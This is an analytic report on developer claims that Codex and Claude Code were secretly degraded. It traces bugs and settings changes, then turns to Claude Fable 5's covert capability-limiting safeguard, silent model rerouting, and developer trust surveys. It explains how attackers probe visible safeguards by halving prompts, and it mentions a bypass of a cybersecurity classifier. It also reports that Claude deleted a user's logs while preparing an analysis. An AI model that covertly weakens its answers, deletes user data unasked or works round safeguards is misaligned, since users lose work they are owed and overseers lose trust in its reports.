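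The team found several small faults, but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in how the software chose words could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, and one answer about English-language code ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that this bug affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it, which could cause trouble if something interrupted the model between the two steps.

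Long sessions were another problem. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the rest, and continues from the summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and tests showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. If each summary kept 90 per cent of the details that matter, only 59 per cent would be left after five summaries. The developer sees the agent get worse over the day, even though the model hasn't changed.

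Some of the change came from users, who were connecting Codex to more outside tools, while the team's tests found that it worked better with simpler setups. Users also complained that tasks took longer, although OpenAI's own measurements showed the service had become faster. The team found a few sessions in which the model kept retrying a task with a longer time limit on each attempt, which would feel slow however fast the servers were.

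Tibo also reports that the team tested two months of prompt changes and found they had not made Codex worse. This counts against the forum user's theory about prompts, at least for Codex, though that user was also complaining about older ChatGPT models. Other parts of the investigation are less conclusive. Hourly use is a rough guide to quality, since people also stop working when they have finished. The tests of different versions covered the program that developers run on their own machines, but the developer who started the forum thread was using Codex on the web.

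### The fault that OpenAI missed

One fault was already in the product when the team published its findings on 31 October. An outside developer tracked it down the following January.

When Codex runs another program, such as a test or a calculation, that program normally inherits environment variables from the developer's machine. Some of these specify the location of fast mathematics libraries or the software for a graphics chip. From version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025, Codex silently deleted those variables at startup. The programs it ran usually kept running, but with slower libraries.

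johnzfitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, measured one calculation at about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, which is 11 times faster. Some work that should have run on a graphics chip was 100 to 300 times slower, by the same account. OpenAI's records support the main claim. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) says the missing variables had caused slowdowns of more than tenfold, and it thanks johnzfitch for the investigation.

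Codex deleted the variables as part of a security measure, a cause that none of the explanations in the forum thread came close to identifying. According to the note accompanying OpenAI's *fix*, engineers had added the measure as a precaution, not because they knew of a threat. The measure therefore made Codex worse for some people, which is close to what users mean when they blame safety. But it was ordinary software security, unrelated to what the model would agree to do.

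The Codex team had compared versions from 0.40 onwards, so its tests covered Codex both with and without the fault. But the fault caused problems only on machines that keep their libraries in unusual places, such as some scientific computing systems, and OpenAI's test machines may not have been set up that way. The engineers had also left the security measure out of their debugging builds, so anyone investigating with one of those would have seen nothing wrong.

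The fault did not exist in September, so it cannot explain complaints from that month. It could explain some later complaints about slowness. The team had attributed the lengthening time limits to a very persistent model, but a program running at a tenth of its normal speed would also make an agent run out of time and try again. Nobody has shown how often that happened. OpenAI merged the fix on 9 January 2026, a day after johnzfitch reported the cause and 100 days after the faulty version came out.

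### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March 2026, complaints about Claude Code grew again. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reports that many people thought Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to save money, or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model the company was testing. Another theory was that Claude had not declined and people had grown used to something that once felt magical.

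The most detailed complaint appeared on 2 April on GitHub, where developers report problems with Claude Code. The account belonged to Stella Laurenzo of AMD, who had linked to it from LinkedIn, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The post analysed 6,852 session files and was far stronger evidence than the mismatched BridgeBench scores that went viral later that month. It reported that the agent now often edited files without reading them first, and estimated that the model's reasoning had shrunk by about 67 per cent by late February.

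According to a note in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a version of the analysis, Claude produced it from the writer's data and had also deleted most of the January logs. A Hacker News user called noxa, who linked to another of benvanik's files, claimed to be the report's author, so the logs may not have been Laurenzo's. Several readers found it odd to use Claude to prove that Claude could no longer think.

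Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo but disagreed with much of her analysis. He called medium effort "a sweet spot" for most users and explained how to raise it, in a reply he also posted on Hacker News as bcherny. Anthropic closed the GitHub issue within a day, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*. But on 7 April it raised the default effort level again, at least for business customers and people who pay by use, the groups named in a changelog entry that VentureBeat describes.

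On 23 April Anthropic published its own findings. It named three changes to Claude Code: a lower default effort level introduced on 4 March, a bug introduced on 26 March that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction added on 16 April to keep replies short. It now called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff". It had fixed all three by 20 April.

The reasoning bug came from a change meant to save money when users resumed sessions they had left for more than an hour. Resuming was expensive because the system had to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to drop the model's old reasoning once, at that point. By mistake, the software kept dropping it on every later turn. The agent kept working but no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier changes.

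The same bug forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have kept in storage, and Anthropic thinks this used up people's allowances faster. On the day the bug went live, the company separately announced that subscribers would reach their session limits sooner during busy hours, according to VentureBeat. A developer who hit the limit sooner than usual that week could not tell whether the cause was the deliberate restriction, the bug or both.

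Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and a separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. It had also passed human and automated code reviews. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and its surrounding files to Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, which users had been complaining about, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

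### What Laurenzo got right

Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse and that Anthropic had reduced how much the model reasoned by default. In his first reply, Cherny also confirmed the other relevant change, "adaptive thinking", which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and which lets the model set how long it reasons about each step.

The dispute was mainly about hidden reasoning. In March, Anthropic stopped showing users the model's reasoning by default, which also removed it from the session files on their machines. The analysis put the worst of the decline at around 8 March and linked it to the missing reasoning, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse's *Claude Code's Performance Degrades Significantly for Complex Engineering Tasks Following February Updates* (2026). Cherny replied that the model was still reasoning and that Claude, reading the files, had probably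 mistaken hidden reasoning for absent reasoning. If so, the files from March onwards can't be used to measure how much the model was thinking, though they still record whether it read a file before editing it, because Claude Code logs those actions separately.

*The Claude Code Nerf* reports that the company began hiding reasoning on 5 March. If so, this does not explain the fall by late February. Adaptive thinking might, but Opus 4.6 was also a new model, so comparing January with late February would mean comparing two models that behave differently, and much of the January evidence was gone. Shorter reasoning is also not always worse. The 67 per cent figure lost these qualifications as it spread. On 7 April, a popular post on X claimed that somebody had measured Claude as 67 per cent "dumber".

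Anthropic's report confirms the general complaint but explains little of Laurenzo's own case. The reasoning bug was only a week old when she posted, and the instruction to be brief came two weeks later. The remaining cause is the lower default effort, but according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo told Cherny that her team had already been using maximum effort without any benefit. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, had the same experience. Anthropic's list of causes probably omits whatever went wrong for these users before 26 March.

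Adaptive thinking is a plausible cause of the poor results. Some hours after his first reply, Cherny read five sessions that another user had sent in. He wrote that this user had high effort on throughout, so the default effort setting was not the cause. The model had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had done no reasoning, but it was correct where it had reasoned at length. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while the company investigated. One person said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent in the sessions tried it and kept getting poor results.

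Anthropic's April report does not mention adaptive thinking. The engineers may have ruled it out, or they may have considered it a property of the model and so outside the scope of a report about Claude Code. The report also says that the company's API, which developers use to access the models from their own software, was unaffected. Yet in the discussion that bcherny joined, one developer reported the same decline while using Claude through a different harness, and another reported it in GitHub's Copilot. These are only two anecdotes, but they are hard to explain if all the faults were in Claude Code.

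Outside estimates do not establish how large the decline was. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites Dave Kennedy, the head of a security firm, whose team measured a 47 per cent fall in code quality. Anthropic's own tests showed a 3 per cent loss from the brevity instruction and a slight loss from lower effort. In tests by the security company Veracode, cited in the same article, Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, hardly different from the 51 and 50 per cent for two older Claude models.

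### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Many developers still believed that Anthropic had weakened Claude because it could not keep up with demand. When Fortune asked, the company acknowledged that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It had also suffered outages and tightened its limits. In May, Orosz (2026) was still asking in *The Pulse* whether capacity shortages explained how the company treated developers. Anthropic staff denied that the company degrades its models to serve more people.

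All three changes in the April report were partly ways to save computing power. Lower effort uses less of it, dropping old reasoning means less computing when a session resumes, and shorter replies mean less text to generate. Anthropic also gave reasons that would apply even with spare capacity, such as shorter waits for users. It is fair to say that the company was economising when it damaged its product, but the evidence doesn't show that it was hiding a shortage or that it expected the damage.

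Noxa went further, claiming that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers and had hidden the reasoning "so no one could notice". The published session analysis cannot establish a motive, and hiding the reasoning also had an innocent benefit, since Anthropic no longer had to spend time summarizing it. But as a result, when Laurenzo's analysis appeared in April, users' recent session files lacked the evidence that might have cleared the company.

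### The cases compared

The table separates the fault that johnzfitch found from the Codex investigation that missed it.

| Case | Was there a real decline? | Did the company intend it? | Was safety the reason? | How long until the company acknowledged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | No | No | 24 days to the first notice of any fault, 35 days for the routing error |
| Codex, 2025 | Partly: several small faults and changes in use | No | No | 39 days from the new model's launch to a public plan to investigate |
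| Codex library fault, 2025–26 | Yes, on some machines | No, but the measure that caused it was deliberate | A security precaution in the program, not a safeguard on the model | 100 days from release to fix |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | Lower effort was deliberate, with a small expected loss; the other damage was accidental | No | 50 days for lower effort, 28 for lost reasoning, 7 for the brevity instruction |

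The 50 days for lower effort cover the time from the change to Anthropic's admission that it was a mistake. Anthropic had told users about the change when it happened, in a dialog that many seem to have missed or forgotten.

None of these cases supports the idea that safety training had "lobotomised" the models. But they are a poor sample for judging how often that idea is right, because each began with a sudden decline. A model that had been overcautious since its release would not have triggered a similar investigation. All three cases also came before Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards interrupt some ordinary coding work.

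### What a company can settle about itself

A company can find out when a fault began, which requests it affected and whether removing it helps. Nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out that the routing error had affected 0.8 per cent of requests. Its engineers could also remove lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and measure the effect of each, which is how they found the damage caused by the brevity instruction.

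It is hard for a company to show that its list of faults is complete. OpenAI's engineers worked full-time for a week, tested the right versions and still missed a fault that could slow a program tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic announced one incident, then two bugs, then that one of those bugs had spread to another model, and finally described three bugs. Such corrections are normal in engineering, but someone who already suspects the company will see each one as a sign that it is holding something back.

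A company's statements about its motives also deserve less weight. Its engineers may sincerely say they never meant to reduce quality, even if managers set cost targets that make accidental reductions more likely. Admissions deserve more trust than denials, because a company gains little by inventing a mistake. Anthropic's statement that it chose the wrong default is therefore good evidence that it did, and better evidence than its claim in the same report that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim also depends on what counts as a model, because Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results from Claude Code by changing a setting, not the model's weights.

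Early replies can also do lasting harm. Nolan describes users who felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that they were largely to blame. That description is harsher than Cherny's reply on GitHub warrants, since he acknowledged two changes and went through the analysis point by point. But VentureBeat reports that he had also replied "This is false" on X to the charge of a secret nerf. He was denying that the change was secret, though users whose tool had stopped working could easily think he was denying that anything had happened to them.

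### Complaints as fault reports

Both companies said users' complaints had helped them find the faults. The complaints mattered partly because Anthropic's privacy rules limit its engineers' access to people's conversations, especially those that users have not reported. A developer who sends a bad session through the feedback command gives the engineers a conversation they might otherwise be unable to read. In September 2025, user reports led Anthropic to suspect that the bug it had found in Haiku 3.5 was also affecting Opus 3, and it withdrew the faulty code there too.

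OpenAI improved its feedback command in the first days of its investigation so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact machine that produced it. They were soon reviewing more than 100 reports a day. Some described answers that changed language halfway through, which matched a bug the engineers had found in how the software chose words. A symptom as strange as a sentence turning into Korean can help engineers find a cause, whereas they would have learned almost nothing from a complaint that the model had been "nerfed".

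Developers can file useful reports even when their theory about the cause is mistaken. In the Claude Code discussion, one user sent Cherny the identifier of a poor session and mentioned that it had run at about 3 a.m. Greenwich time, as far from peak hours as possible. The user evidently suspected throttling. A bad result at a quiet hour is weak evidence against the idea that Claude gets worse when the servers are busy, and the identifier let Anthropic look for another cause.

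Developers can diagnose problems better when they can read the code. The Codex program is open source, so johnzfitch could find the change that deleted the variables, write a short test that reproduced the problem, and report the cause to OpenAI along with the symptom. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. Laurenzo had far more data but could not inspect Anthropic's servers or see the reasoning it had hidden, so her analysis led to an argument about what the data meant.

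Only developers who kept their session files have even that much data. According to noxa, Claude Code deletes these files after 20 days unless the user changes a setting. Without that change, a developer who begins to suspect a decline after a month of bad results will already have lost the files from the good sessions.

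## Cases in which companies restricted or rerouted models out of users' sight

When developers accused Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude in 2025 and early 2026, the company found bugs and a badly chosen setting. In June 2026 it announced a restriction that would weaken Claude's answers to certain requests without telling the user, which was much closer to what those developers had suspected. By then, OpenAI had twice started sending some requests to a model other than the one the user had picked, and some users found out only because the answers felt different.

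### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with four new safeguards. Three covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. When a request triggered one of these three, users could see that it fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The fourth covered requests for help with building frontier language models, the most capable kind. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes how Anthropic first described it in the model's system card, the document in which a company reports its safety tests. The examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and longest stage of training), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Users would see no notice, and Fable would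 not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead "limit effectiveness", and it named three ways of doing so:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that a provider can switch on for particular requests.

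Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The share could be much larger within those organisations. If they send an average amount of traffic, they account for at most 0.1 per cent of the total, so about 30 per cent of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If they send ten times the average, the figure is about 3 per cent.

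A later edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early, cruder prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model, and that the launched version did not increase the apparent distress. The prototypes' effects come close to those of a "lobotomised" model, but the safeguard acted only on particular requests as they arrived, so a developer who asked Fable to fix a login test should have got the full model.

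Anthropic disclosed all this, but not prominently. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the disclosure was on page 13 of the 319-page system card. In its launch post, which presumably had many more readers, Anthropic described only the three visible safeguards and promised to tell users when one of them sent a request to Opus. It added that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as the less restricted Mythos 5. The hidden safeguard caused no fallback, so the few sessions it affected would have counted towards that 95 per cent.

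Fable's hidden safeguard did not reroute requests, and critics had read about the policy in the documentation. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reported that researchers had caught Fable quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not mention it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model. Both reports seem to confuse the hidden safeguard with the visible ones, or with the version that replaced it.

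Steering the chosen model can be harder to detect than rerouting a request to another one. A provider's records can show which model answered a rerouted request, but when the chosen model is steered, the log can accurately list the same name as before. Outsiders also had very little time to look, because Anthropic announced a policy change on 10 June and suspended the model on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to it.

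### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic restricted this kind of work partly because it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards, although it wrote in the system card that it was unsure how severe that risk was. It also worried that Claude might turn out to have harmful aims and undermine the work of a laboratory that relied heavily on it for research. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that there was also a national security reason, which was that Claude should not help foreign adversaries optimise their AI chips.

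*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a statement in which the company explains why it did not tell users about the safeguard. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic release Fable sooner and with very few false alarms.

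The argument that visible notices make safeguards easier to probe is sound. If one of 16 passages in a prompt triggers a safeguard, and a notice appears each time, an attacker can identify the passage in four tries by repeatedly removing half the passages and checking whether the notice still appears. If the safeguard is instead hidden and only lowers the model's success rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the attacker would need about 80 answers to each version of the prompt to tell reliably whether the safeguard was on, by the standard formula for comparing two success rates. An attacker who cannot find the boundary cannot easily word a request to fall just outside it, so the company has less need for a wide safety margin.

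A researcher whose request Anthropic had flagged by mistake would also have needed dozens of repeated runs to find out, and would have had no reason to start. The laboratories that Anthropic most wanted to hinder can best afford hundreds of runs, and they could learn from the system card what to look for. A hidden safeguard of this kind probably works best against casual users, who are the least likely to train a frontier model.

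Anthropic also kept its cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible, although it considered those the areas where misuse could be catastrophic. It evidently thought visible safeguards could be strong enough if it had time to build them, so its argument for secrecy in June depended mostly on the launch date.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to apply its cybersecurity and biology filters, though he found them annoying, because it told users when a filter was triggered. He asked why Anthropic did not treat AI research requests the same way. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned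 AI". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to keep its best model out of rivals' frontier work, even for partly competitive reasons, but calls the original design a serious mistake.

Understanding AI describes fears that the policy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Anthropic's results show how making a safeguard visible helps with benchmarking. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent, Fable 5 84.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 82.7 per cent. Fable, the public version, therefore lost most of Mythos's lead over Opus. The system card provides a likely explanation, reporting that 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts hit a safeguard and finished on Opus. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have published the lower score without being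 able to explain it.

Users also can't work around a restriction they don't know about. A developer who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, report the mistake or try another company's model, but one who receives a subtly poor design for a training system may build it, pay for the computing time and spend weeks looking for the fault. Many people therefore called the policy "sabotage", though Anthropic had described making Claude less effective and had not mentioned inserting errors.

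Many people suspected a commercial motive. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public little more than a week earlier. Lambert saw the policy as a way to entrench Anthropic's lead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed instead that the leading laboratory stop using its best model for frontier research while others remain free to do so.

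A visible block would also have stopped rivals from using Fable, so a wish to protect its lead does not by itself explain why Anthropic hid the safeguard. Hiding it could have hurt rivals more, because misled competitors would waste time on Fable instead of switching to another model. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it wanted this effect. But the company was asking users to trust its motives in an area where the same action could serve both safety and profit, and it had removed the notice that would have let them check how narrowly it applied the rule.

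### What the reversal cost

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and developers who call the model from their own software would get a refusal with a reason. This met Lambert's main objection. Willison welcomed the change but still wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

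Anthropic's argument implied that the change would cause more false alarms, and a spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more. In the revised system card, the company wrote that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch quickly and would improve precision later. It has not published a false-alarm rate for either version of this safeguard, so outsiders cannot work out how many harmless requests were blocked because of the reversal.

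A later Anthropic help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists frontier model development, biology and distillation as the three categories with the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. If that is right, the extra false alarms may have been few or may not have lasted.

"Lowest" is only a ranking, though, and it depends on what the company counts as a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines a false positive as the classifier reacting to something outside the area it is meant to cover, so a harmless question inside that area doesn't count. If a student asks about viruses for an essay and is sent to a weaker model, the company could therefore count that as a correct result, even though the student would call it a false alarm.

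Many of the complaints about Fable that summer were unrelated to the reversal. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable "What is protein?" and the model fell back to Opus, presumably because of the biology safeguard. From July onwards, false alarms interrupted ordinary coding, partly because Anthropic had added a cybersecurity classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way around the original one. The original classifier had been visible to users from the start, but Anthropic has not said whether its notices helped the researchers, so the bypass does not prove that visible safeguards are easy to probe. Anthropic also found that weaker models could do everything the bypass had unlocked.

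Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing. It now charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier development classifiers block before the model has written anything. On its help page, Anthropic says this is meant to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge makes each probe cost money without hiding anything from the user. But developers also pay for some requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake, which could cause resentment too.

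### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI publicly announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

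Later that month, users of GPT-4o protested after noticing that some replies seemed to come from a different model. According to Wu, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that OpenAI had started testing the system. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced the next day, Turley said that ChatGPT chose a model separately for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

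The users were right about the switching, though OpenAI had announced the plan, as it said. But the announcement gave no start date, and it referred to "acute distress", while Turley described a broader category, "sensitive and emotional topics". That could include a sad story or a conversation about a break-up, which few people would expect "acute distress" to cover. Someone who had read the announcement carefully could still have been surprised when a mildly emotional message got a reply in an unfamiliar style.

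Asking ChatGPT which model is active is also an unreliable check when the system chooses a model for each message. A user might get a GPT-5 reply to an emotional message and then ask which model is answering. Because that question isn't emotional, the system might send it to GPT-4o, which would correctly name itself, and the user would conclude that GPT-4o had written the earlier reply too.

OpenAI thought the other model would handle these conversations better. Unlike in Fable's case, it was not trying to make the answers worse. But people who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner still lost something, and a benchmark of ability would not have measured that loss.

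### Security work in Codex

OpenAI did something similar to programmers in early 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published on 5 February, presented GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and warned that automated monitoring might affect people doing security work. According to *Cyber Safety*, part of OpenAI's documentation, the company may reroute developers' requests to GPT-5.2, an older model, if its detection systems wrongly flag their work as an attack. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

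On 12 February, a developer who paid for Codex noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. The developer turned on detailed logs, found that GPT-5.2 was answering, and posted the evidence under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The developer also reported having gone through OpenAI's verification for security work.

This complaint about a nerfed model was easier to settle than most because the log recorded the model's name. The developer's impression alone would have proved little, since a tool can slow down for many reasons. The same log check on Fable 5 in June would probably have shown nothing unusual. The developer suggested a post by someone at OpenAI as a possible explanation instead of assuming that the company was saving money.

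By the end of April, Codex users could see the rerouting without searching their logs, because the product displayed a notice. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes the notice and a harsher measure. After repeated flags, OpenAI reroutes everything from an account until the user gets verified or the restriction expires. By then, developers had reported dozens of false alarms on GitHub. A programmer whose whole account OpenAI had restricted would find Codex worse at everything, including tasks unrelated to security, and without the notice could easily have concluded that OpenAI had nerfed the model for everyone.

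### Telling the public and telling the user

In each of these cases, the company had disclosed something beforehand, but it did not tell users when it was restricting their requests.

| Case | What the company had published | What the user saw at the time | How the user could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | A post announcing the plan | Nothing, unless they asked | Ask which model was active |
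| Codex, February 2026 | A warning that monitoring might affect security work | No notice, by one developer's account | Turn on detailed logs |
| Codex, April 2026 | Documentation naming the fallback model | A notice in the product | Read the notice or the logs |
| Fable 5 at launch | A passage in the system card | Nothing | Compare dozens of answers |
| Fable 5 after the reversal | The revised system card and a help page | A notice every time | Read the notice |

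Disclosing a policy in a document helps the public judge it. A few people read the Fable 5 card, and their complaints led Anthropic to change the policy within two days. If Anthropic had left the safeguard out of the card, outsiders might never have discovered it.

Notifying users when an answer is restricted helps them decide what to do next. It also limits suspicion. If Anthropic tells users every time it restricts an answer, and they believe it, they can assume that a bad answer without a notice has some other cause. Disclosing the practice in a document without notifying users each time increases suspicion, because people who have read the document know that some bad answers are deliberate but can't tell which.

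### The promise from April

Seven weeks before launching Fable, Anthropic ended its investigation of Claude Code by stating that it never intentionally degrades its models. Many developers would see the June policy as plainly contradicting that statement.

The two statements had different scopes. In April, Anthropic was responding to complaints about ordinary programming and suspicions of cost-cutting. In June, it described a limit on a narrow kind of request to a new model, and gave safety and competition as its reasons. The April statement may have been entirely true when Anthropic made it, and the June policy is not evidence that the company had lied about the faults of the spring.

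But people usually hear "never" as a commitment, and the June safeguard intentionally made a model less effective. Anthropic also could not easily say that it had changed only the product around the model, as it could with the default effort setting, because steering vectors and fine-tuning alter the model's own calculations. Anthropic could more accurately have said in April that it does not reduce quality to save money or cope with demand. That would have been just as reassuring about the complaints of the time, and the June policy would not have contradicted it.

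### What one confirmed case should do to other suspicions

After June 2026, a developer who got a bad answer from a model could point to a case in which a leading company had planned to weaken answers secretly. How much that case supports the developer's suspicion that their answer was secretly weakened depends mostly on what they had asked about.

Suppose that Fable fails 20 per cent of ordinary tasks for ordinary reasons, and that the hidden safeguard affected 0.03 per cent of requests and made every one of them fail. Then the share of all failures that the safeguard caused is:

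0.0003 ÷ (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0015

That is about one failure in 670. Even while the policy was in force, someone whose website code came out wrong would almost certainly have been mistaken to blame the safeguard. But if it touched three in ten requests from a team building a training pipeline at one of the affected organisations, the same calculation gives 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68 per cent of failures, so that team should have suspected the safeguard first.

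The case also affects how far to trust Anthropic in general. It shows that the company could weaken answers selectively and was willing to do so without notice. Before June, sceptics could only guess at both. On the other hand, Anthropic described the policy in its own document, which a company intent on secrecy would not have done. The backlash has also given it more reason not to try again.

Suppose a developer had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Anthropic secretly cuts quality to save money. If they judge the June policy to be twice as likely from a company that does that as from one that doesn't, their estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. The factor of two is a judgement, and someone who sees the safety motive as sincere might choose a number close to one. Getting from 10 per cent to near certainty would take a much larger factor.

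Some reactions went further. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote in a post that Goldman quotes that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball was treating one hidden safeguard as evidence about safeguards in general, including those that stop real attacks. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when someone asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease. The system card had described a restriction on building frontier language models, which generally would not cover medical AI. However, Anthropic's visible biology safeguard did block a lot of medical research.

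Lambert edited his article on 11 June to praise the quick change, but added that it did not fully restore trust. He also reported that Anthropic's actions had united and motivated his colleagues who build open models. If more developers switch to open models as a result, a safeguard meant to slow the spread of powerful AI may have encouraged some people to work on models that no provider can restrict.

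It is harder to tell whether the case has changed how developers explain ordinary bad answers. The people quoted above were reacting to the policy in the week it became public, and nobody seems to have counted how many later complaints cite it. Osmani, a developer who wrote about Fable after its return in July, called the guardrails a growing pain and kept using the model, but firmly asked Anthropic to show users what was happening: "surface what's happening and the anxiety goes away."

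## Developer surveys on trust in AI tools and their safeguards

Several organisations survey thousands of developers about AI each year, which gives at least a rough idea of how common an attitude is. Their published figures on trust mostly cover whether developers trust a model's answers to be correct, not whether they trust the companies that restrict the model.

### One survey, two trust questions

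The best-known survey comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that 46 per cent of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI output. The site's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) then reported "a huge increase" in trust, from 31 per cent to more than 87 per cent.

Much of this jump could come from a change in the question. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), people rated their trust in "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 the company dropped the word "accuracy", added AI agents, and replaced the scale with statements about when people trust the output.

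| Year | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Highly trust | 3.1% |
| 2025 | Somewhat trust | 29.6% |
| 2025 | Somewhat distrust | 26.1% |
| 2025 | Highly distrust | 19.6% |
| 2026 | I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| 2026 | I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| 2026 | I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
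| 2026 | I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| 2026 | I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The remaining 21.6 per cent in 2025 presumably chose a neutral answer, which the 2026 question did not offer. A developer who runs every AI-written patch through a test suite could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without any change of mind. Stack Overflow reached 87 per cent by counting everyone who expressed any trust at all, including those who trust AI only with low-risk work. Counting only the people who trust it for many tasks gives 23 per cent, which is lower than the 33 per cent who trusted its accuracy in 2025. (The company's figure of 31 per cent for 2025 does not match its own results from that year.)

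Stack Overflow also asked how favourably developers view AI tools, and changed that question less. The favourable share rose from 59.7 to 62.0 per cent, and the unfavourable share from 20.4 to 21.5 per cent. The "very favorable" share grew more, from 22.9 to 31.6 per cent, but this may be partly because Stack Overflow changed the next answer down from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable".

An earlier fall was larger, from more than 70 per cent favourable in 2023 and 2024 to 60 per cent in 2025. Complaints about nerfed models probably don't explain it, because the 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June (ADTmag, 2026), before OpenAI launched GPT-5 and before the faults in Claude and Codex that set off that year's main complaints from developers.

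The company's summaries also need checking against its numbers. The company wrote in its 2025 commentary that the share of professional developers who think AI tools struggle with complex tasks had fallen from 35 to 29 per cent. But in the results below that sentence, 29 per cent is the share who rated the tools good or very good at such tasks, while 41 per cent rated them bad or very poor. The results therefore do not support the improvement described in the commentary.

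### Who answers these surveys

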